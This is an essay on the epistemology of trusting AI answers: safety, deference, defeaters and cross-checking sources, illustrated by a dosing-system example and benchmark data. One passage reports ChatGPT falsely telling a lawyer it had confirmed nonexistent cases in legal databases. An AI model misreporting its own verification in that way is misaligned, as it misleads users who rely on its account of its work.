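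Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that such errors affect how far we are justified in believing a system, in a way that counting errors can't capture. They borrow an example from Humphreys, in which Roger nearly always recognizes pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. In their own example, an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system in 990. If the oncologist and the system disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy, it doesn't follow that the system's verdict is better justified, because we also need to know what its mistakes are like.

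For safety, though, the strangeness of an error doesn't make it a closer possibility. Vandenburgh remarks that mistaking a façade for a barn would also look strange to someone thinking about what the two are made of. Strangeness mainly makes it harder to tell how close an error is, because we can't see any difference between the inputs that cause it and those that don't. The most absurd errors may even be the least dangerous, because safety concerns false beliefs, not false outputs. If the nurse's screen showed "hippopotamus", she wouldn't believe anything about the dose. A plausible error, such as a diagnosis of meningitis for a patient with a brain tumor, is worse.

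A source's occasional strange error therefore doesn't make a particular answer unsafe. Luttie's newspaper probably prints a few absurd mistakes every year, but she still knows that her ticket lost.

### How steady current models are

Recent evidence suggests that both kinds of faulty parachute have counterparts in AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would be right in one try, at least once in four tries, and in all four tries. The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each,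 giving 16 right answers in total.

| Model | One try | At least once in four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time in one try, but on the strictest measure, where one failure in 16 fails a whole family, they passed an average of only 86% of families. If errors were spread at random, a model that was right 99% of the time would pass only about 85% of families, and one that was right 97% of the time would pass about 61%. The best five averaged about 97% in one try but passed many more families than that, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions.

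GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for being right at least once and for being right every time differ by only 0.4 percentage points, so when it answered one of these questions correctly, asking again almost never produced a wrong answer. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the difference is 31 points, so many of its correct answers could easily have been wrong. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the every-time score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

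A model that answers one question correctly every time may still fail a similar one. When one of the best 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three questions in 11 of 324. The variant resembles a barn façade among real barns. Whether someone who asked one of the other three questions has a safe belief depends on how easily she might have asked the fourth, and on whether we accept Williamson's extension of the safety test to similar beliefs.

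These figures probably exaggerate how close error is in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong. Each original question had to make at least one of five earlier models fail at least once in four tries, and each variant had to cause a failure in a slightly larger group of models. The questions also had to be easy to explain and surprising for a model to get wrong, and at least three out of four people had to solve the original. Most of the questions include an image, and misperceiving images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about looking up a dose.

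People also make mistakes on these questions, answering 90.8% of the final original questions correctly when working alone and without tools. Those mistakes don't show that people can't know how many mugs are on a table. So Pritchard can't rely only on the fact that surprising errors occur, and would have to show that such errors could easily have occurred in place of the particular answers people trust.

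### Right in 99 re-runs or in 20

Suppose we could ask the nurse's question 100 times, with the system in the same state each time. If only 20 answers are correct, as we would expect in the lucky-sample case, her belief is unsafe on every version of the safety condition. If 99 are correct, it is much harder to say whether her belief is safe.

If the one wrong answer comes from the random choice of a token, only that choice would have to be different for the nurse to be misled. She then seems to be like Lottie, who would be wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Her belief would be unsafe on Williamson's and Sosa's versions, and apparently on Pritchard's too, since he allows no error in the very nearest worlds. But the same reasoning would apply even if the wrong answer came up once in a billion re-runs. Ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so by this reasoning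 no sampled answer could give anyone knowledge.

This is a general problem for safety. If the future isn't fixed, almost any belief about it has some chance of being false, including the belief that there will be an election next month. One response is to count an error as close only when its chance is high. On this view, the nurse could know the dose when 99 re-runs are correct, but Lottie could also know that her ticket has lost. Small risks also add up. If 100 independent answers each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. A nurse could then know each of 100 doses without knowing that her complete list was correct.

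According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson responds by denying that safety is a matter of low probability. If you are safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, then you are safe from being shot, whereas many small risks can add up to a large one. Being safe must therefore mean that there is no close danger. This account preserves the inference about being shot, but it also means we can't use the figure of 99 in 100 to decide whether an answer is safe.

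Re-runs are also a limited test, because at a temperature of zero a model would normally give the same answer all 100 times, whether it was right or wrong. We would learn more by changing things that might easily have been different, such as the wording of the question or the order in which the system reads its sources. The researchers' question families do something similar.

### Safety and the five cases

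The verdicts below use the broader test, which asks whether the nurse could easily have believed some other, false figure.

| Case | How she might have been misled | Is her belief safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | The momentary fault doesn't happen, and the screen shows 80 mg | No |
| Lucky sample | The software draws another figure | No |
| Shortcut | The manufacturer puts more filler in the tablet | Only if that is a remote possibility |
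| Hidden helper | The engineer is away or misses an error | Yes, if neither could easily happen |
| Lucky source | The query goes to the usual database, which may list a wrong limit | Depends on what counts as the same basis |

The first verdict holds because the corrupted entry is lasting and only the second fault is momentary. Suppose instead that a rare power surge caused both faults at once. In nearly every nearby world there is no surge, and a working system shows 40 mg. The belief is then safe, although here it was true only because two faults offset each other. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in which Jones expects a match to light when he strikes it. A rare burst of radiation lights it, but in all nearby worlds friction would have. Safety doesn't exclude this kind of luck, because the belief would have been true anyway.

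In the lucky-source case, the usual database might list an outdated limit of 60 mg. If the nurse's basis is "what the system shows", she could easily have believed 60 mg, so her belief is unsafe. Williamson individuates bases much more finely. For him, a person who drinks pure water has a different basis for believing it is pure than she would have if someone had secretly poisoned it, even if she couldn't taste the difference. By that standard, an error from the usual database wouldn't count against a belief based on the better one. But then we could also treat "a doubled entry read through a converter that halves it" as a separate basis, and that basis never gives a wrong figure for this drug. Williamson acknowledges that safety faces the same generality problem as reliabilism.

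Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe, and Bogardus offers a counterexample to that requirement. We can see the appeal of their position by imagining a dosing system about to break down. The nurse asks her question a second before the table becomes corrupted, and the system, still working, reads her the correct entry. She could very easily have asked too late and believed the dose was 80 mg. Yet nothing had gone wrong when she asked, so it is tempting to say that she knows the dose.

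### Temp's thermometer and Pritchard's combined view

Safety may also be too weak. Temp is always right about the temperature because his hidden helper adjusts the heating to match the broken thermometer. If the helper is dependable, Temp could not easily have formed a false belief. He passes the broader test too, because the helper would have made any reading true. But he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because his beliefs ought to depend on how warm the room is, and the helper has reversed that dependence.

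Pritchard concludes that a theory of knowledge has to respect two separate intuitions, that knowledge excludes luck and that it comes from ability. On his *anti-luck virtue epistemology*, a person has knowledge when her true belief is both safe and the product of her abilities. The driver among the façades has good eyesight but an unsafe belief, while Temp has a safe belief but lacks the right kind of ability. Pritchard thinks these cases show that neither condition can replace the other.

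The combined view less clearly excludes Temp. Pritchard doesn't require ability to be the main explanation of success, and Temp does read the dial competently. Pritchard can reply that reading a dial isn't enough when that skill plays no part in making the dial match the room. Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* that the two conditions still don't guarantee the right *direction of fit*, roughly that the belief should fit the facts and not the other way round.

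The hidden engineer gets the direction right because he changes the figure to fit the drug. The counterpart of Temp's helper would be a manufacturer who saw 15 mg on the nurse's screen and altered the drug until 15 mg really was its limit. On the combined view, the belief of the nurse with the hidden engineer is safe as long as he is dependable, and whether she knows the dose depends on whether his ability can count. The ability condition also matters more in the shortcut case. Suppose the manufacturer would never change the tablet and we consider only questions about this drug. The nurse's belief is then safe, so Pritchard can deny that she knows the dose only by denying that judging doses by tablet size is the right kind of ability.

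## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI system?

Deference means believing an answer because the source gave it, without checking it. The nurse deferred in the cancelling-errors case, and on most theories she didn't come to know the dose. But she was reasonable to believe the screen, and she would have been just as reasonable if the conversion fault had not occurred and she had believed something false. A colleague who ignored the screen and guessed 40 mg would have been right but less reasonable.

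Whether it is reasonable for a person to defer to an AI system depends on the evidence she has when she decides, but whether she gains knowledge by deferring also depends on facts she may be unable to discover. Only her evidence can guide her decision, because nobody can follow the advice "defer unless hidden faults are cancelling each other out."

### What changes when the nurse hears of the fault

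Suppose an engineer tells the nurse the next morning that the dose table was already corrupt when she asked. This is a defeater, so she should stop believing that the limit is 40 mg until she has looked it up elsewhere, even though 40 mg is correct.

Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a printed reference that gives 20 mg. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the person's grounds don't support the belief. The engineer's news is mainly undercutting because it concerns the system, not the drug.

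She should give up her belief even though it is true, because she can't tell that it is true and most people who rely on a corrupt entry end up with a false belief. The engineer's news doesn't make it unreasonable for her to have held the belief yesterday. She should give it up even if he is mistaken and the table is fine, since she has good reason to believe him. If he then explains that a second fault halved the figure and happened to make it right, she can believe again that the limit is 40 mg, and she would know this on his word instead of the system's.

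Learning that a fault affects one query in 1,000 gives a user little reason to doubt any particular answer, since she already knows that software sometimes fails. She has much more reason to doubt an answer if she learns that the fault affected that query. The case is harder if a warning about the fault sat unread in her inbox. If reading such warnings is part of her job, many people would call her belief unreasonable even though she had no idea of the problem, but philosophers disagree about whether evidence she should have had counts as a defeater.

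DuVall (2026) explains in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that reductionists, who hold the stricter view of testimony, require positive reasons to think that a source is reliable, as well as the absence of defeaters. The main disagreement about AI systems is over what those reasons could be.

### Deferring as a patient defers to a doctor

People constantly defer to doctors and structural engineers whose reasoning they can't follow. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that this practice can be a model for using AI systems whose workings nobody can follow either. Ross starts from John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have better reason to believe an expert than to trust her own reasoning. This happens when she hasn't carried out the inquiry herself, couldn't carry it out, and couldn't assess the expert's evidence. Ross adapts these conditions for opaque AI in settings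 where mistakes can do harm:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the opaque model.
2. Transparent models can't in practice do the task.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque model well enough in the time available.

Bell (2026) shows in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* why the first condition mentions scale. If the condition required only that nobody had done the task, people could defer to an AI on very easy questions just because they hadn't bothered to answer them.

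These conditions count against asking a language model to recall dose limits, because an ordinary database can supply them and people can inspect its entries. The conditions are easier to meet when the task is predicting how a new drug will interact with hundreds of others.

But the conditions explain why someone might need to defer, not which source deserves deference. A person who can't cast or assess a horoscope is in the same position towards an astrologer as towards a doctor. Hardwig assumes the other party is a genuine expert. On Ross's account, patients can identify genuine doctors because institutions license them and can revoke their licenses. AI systems would need a similar system of certification, and certifiers could use the reliability indicators that Durán and Formanek list.

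Ross admits that AI has too short a history to show which kinds of certification work, and tentatively suggests counting a model's passes through its training data instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because a licensing board can see from years of practice how a doctor treats new patients, while passes through the same data are more like rereading a textbook.

### Why familiar tests work badly on chatbots

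Without a certificate to rely on, people judge an unfamiliar source by its standing, by whether it sounds like an expert and by whether its claims are plausible. They may also test it on things they already know, or compare it with other sources. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that all five methods work badly on chatbots.

Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority, because it has a model of language but no separate model of what the language is about. Sounding like an expert is some evidence of expertise in people, who usually learn facts along with the jargon, but a chatbot can learn the style without the facts. Plausibility helps readers reject absurd answers but doesn't support sensible-looking ones, because a chatbot may present a guess in the same way as an established fact.

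Testing a chatbot on familiar material can also mislead. In 2023, Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a few philosophy papers. When asked directly, ChatGPT said it had no information. But if Magnus first asked about a well-known related argument, it often answered well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. A user who knew only the related argument would have seen the good answer and then trusted what ChatGPT said about the thesis. With a human expert, it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended at the same point as the user's.

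Some of this is out of date, because a system that searches a drug database and quotes the entry can rely on the database's authority, which the ChatGPT of 2023 couldn't do. The point about style still holds. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues write that users should ideally trust a model only as far as it is trustworthy, but that its hidden workings and fluent conversation make this difficult. In March 2023, one of them asked ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted, and it answered 1802, while Google Search gave 1503. A reader who knew nothing about Leonardo couldn't have told from the answer alone that the date was wrong.

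Magnus concludes, following the sociologist Harry Collins, that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. The nurse has one, because she has checked dozens of the system's answers. But her checks support its next answer only if the next question is similar enough to the earlier ones.

### A good record on which questions?

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November midterms in the United States. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

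Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Someone who knew Claude only from other work would not have expected this. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% of the picture puzzles correctly in one try. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, but the contrast still shows that a good score on picture puzzles is a weak reason to trust a system about polling places. Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so even a good record on voting questions may not hold in another state or at a later election. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a record earned through one interface may not apply to another.

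Defining the domain more narrowly leaves fewer checked answers in it. Suppose the nurse has checked 36 answers and found no errors. At 95% confidence, this rules out only error rates above about 8%. If just three of the 36 were doses for children, her record for children's doses rules out only error rates above about 63%. To apply the 8% figure to children's doses, she needs a reason to think the system handles them in the same way as the others. She can get that from knowing how the system works, or from someone who does.

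### Reporting an authority and doing one's job

One reason to defer to an AI system would be that it only repeats what a competent authority has said. According to the UC Irvine program, Mark's conditions for justified belief are that an authority in the relevant field has asserted the claim, that the model reliably reports the assertion, and that the user justifiably believes it does.

Magnus describes a legal case that shows what can go wrong when no authority has made the assertion a chatbot seems to report. In 2023, a US judge fined two lawyers for citing nonexistent court opinions they had got from ChatGPT. When one of them asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, although it couldn't search any. No judge had written the opinions, and the lawyers could have discovered this by looking up the cases.

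In the cancelling-errors case, the nurse has good reason to think that the system reports official limits correctly, but the system is unreliable about this drug while the entry is corrupt. So she isn't justified if all of Mark's conditions are necessary. That would be too strict a standard of reasonableness, which should require only that she have good reason to believe the conditions hold.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) start instead from what a system is for. They object that official guidelines list features of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, without explaining why those features belong on the list. On their account, a person or thing is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its function. A system for diagnosing cancer ought to recognize common tumors even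 if its developers didn't design it to, so working as designed isn't enough to make it trustworthy.

This helps with the shortcut case, where nothing malfunctions in the engineer's sense. The dosing system works as it always has, but people use it to find safe doses, and it gets 10 drugs in 100 wrong. The account also explains how a right answer can come from a malfunction. Simion and Kelp count a heart as malfunctioning when it doesn't work in the way that normally makes it pump blood reliably. By that standard, the dosing system malfunctioned when two faults produced the correct figure.

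The account also allows for degrees of trustworthiness, which depend on how many tasks a system is good for and how strongly it is disposed to do each one. A dosing system can therefore be trustworthy about most drugs but not about one. The account's weakness is that it attributes obligations to systems. A corkscrew has a function, but it would be odd to say that it has an obligation to anyone. It may be enough to say that a system should do its job well and that users need evidence that it does. Users can't observe a system's dispositions directly, so they still depend on records and certificates.

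### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the nurse has found a system that deserves deference, but she is inclined to disagree with one of its answers. On the *preemption* view, which Zagzebski defends for human authorities, she should let the system's answer replace her own reasons. On the *total evidence* view, she should add the answer to her own reasons. Lange (2025) applies both views to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and prefers the total evidence view.

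The best argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose a nurse needs to know whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. The system answers such questions correctly 95% of the time and the nurse 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the system will be right in about 89% of those disagreements. If she always deferred to the system, her accuracy would be 95%. It would fall to 82.5% if she instead followed her own opinion in a random half of the disagreements.

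But weighing the evidence doesn't require splitting the disagreements evenly. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, a nurse who weighed everything correctly would still accept the system's answer, but with 89% confidence instead of 95%. She would overrule it only if her own evidence were stronger than its record, for instance if she saw that someone had entered the wrong patient's details. Weighing the evidence correctly is therefore at least as accurate as preemption. But people may weigh it badly, and preemption protects those who overrate their own judgment.

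Lange thinks that AI makes the standard objections to preemption more serious. When a system is successful, users may assume that it has taken their reasons into account when it hasn't. The system may also shape what they read without their noticing, and show none of the hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. If it gives no reasons, a doctor who sets aside her own in favor of its answer no longer has any reasons to work with. The strength of these objections varies between systems, since many language models give reasons, though these don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

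On Lange's rule, a user should withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, she should defer. The nurse had none of these grounds when she asked about the dose, but the engineer's news gave her the second. With this rule, the two views differ little in practice. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a limited form of preemption that also permits disagreement with an authority in a restricted range of cases.

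Preemption normally presupposes an authority, and it isn't obvious that a machine can be one. Rico Hauswald argues that it can. As Bell reports, Hauswald noticed that people defer to things without beliefs. He therefore defines an epistemic authority as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe it. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate they are.

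This dispute matters little for whether deference is reasonable, because a forester can reasonably believe what tree rings indicate whether or not the rings are an authority. It matters more for preemption. A doctor's opinion can replace a patient's own reasons partly because the doctor has heard those reasons and taken them into account, which tree rings can't do. An AI system can take a patient's kidney disease into account, but only if someone has told it or it can find the record.

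### What a second source adds

Pritchard argues on grounds of safety that trusting generative AI is not by itself a route to knowledge, and he recommends combining it with independent support. Users should be alert to invented facts and check what they read. In a separate argument, he uses a skydiver's reserve parachute to show how safety differs from reliability. The main parachute is reliable because it seldom fails, but the reserve adds safety because both could not easily fail on the same jump. A second source of information might help in a similar way, provided the two sources don't share a weakness. If the same careless person packed both parachutes, the reserve would add much less safety.

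The same is true of asking a second AI system, as a calculation shows. Suppose a question has one right answer and four wrong ones. Each of two systems is right 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly, so it gives each wrong answer 2.5% of the time. If the systems are independent, the chances are:

both right: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

both wrong with the same answer: 4 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0025

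Suppose two AI systems are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. If both are right in 81% of cases and they agree in 81.25%, an answer they agree on has about a 99.7% chance of being right (0.81 / 0.8125). But if they share all their errors, they always agree, and their answer is right only 90% of the time, so consulting the second system adds nothing.

If the second system copies the first on one question in ten and is independent on the rest, their agreement is right about 98.5% of the time. That is still good, but a mistaken agreement is almost five times as likely as it would be if the systems were fully independent. Agreement is also less reliable when errors are concentrated on the same wrong answer. If the systems are independent but every error falls on one tempting answer, such as an outdated limit, agreement is right about 98.8% of the time.

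The calculation helps settle a disagreement between Ross and Magnus. Ross thinks there may be no better way to show that an opaque model is trustworthy than to build several with different designs and training data and see whether they reach the same decision. Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots is hardly better than consulting one. Ross is right if the systems are independent, but Magnus is right if they learned from much the same text. Asking one chatbot to confirm its own answer, as the lawyer did, provides almost no independent evidence. A second program would not help the nurse if it read the same corrupt table, however different its design.

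A user who relies on agreement also has to find another way to decide when the systems disagree. In the example, two independent systems disagree on almost 19% of questions.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers don't require a second source because people can check them directly. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to take each point in a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant, which can be calculated from these formulas, measures how the map stretches or shrinks the space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can reverse the map.

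A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. To check a counterexample of this kind, a mathematician calculates the map's Jacobian determinant and confirms that it is a nonzero constant. She then shows that the map can't be reversed, for instance by finding two different points that it sends to the same place.

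Suppose Fable had arrived at the formulas through two errors that cancelled out, or by a lucky draw. A mathematician who did the calculation would still know that the conjecture is false, because her belief would rest on the calculation, which would have exposed a false counterexample. The odd origin of the formulas would explain only why she had something to check, just as the coincidence in Greco's example only reminds the detective of neglected evidence.

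The nurse can't check a dose in this way, because she can't tell from the figure 40 mg alone whether it is right. She can look up the limit in the printed reference, and if she believes it on that basis, the system's faults no longer matter. She then defers to the publisher instead of the system. Similarly, someone who accepts the counterexample because Tao has vouched for it defers to Tao. If the nurse only glances at the screen to see whether the figure looks plausible, she still defers to the system, since 80 mg would have looked just as plausible as 40 mg.

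Magnus asks why anyone who plans to consult traditional sources should consult a chatbot first. The question is fair for a dose, because looking one up takes about as long as checking it. But consulting a chatbot first makes sense when an answer is far harder to find than to check, as with the Jacobian counterexample.

Checking everything would remove much of the benefit of asking. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of following how a process produced it. Suppose the nurse takes two minutes to look up a dose in the printed reference. If one in 20 of the system's answers is wrong, she will find an error every 40 minutes of checking, on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding an error will take more than 33 hours on average. Whether that time is well spent depends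 on what a wrong dose would do to the patient and what else she could do for patients in that time. She might reasonably check every dose of a drug that is dangerous in slight excess and defer to the system about other drugs.
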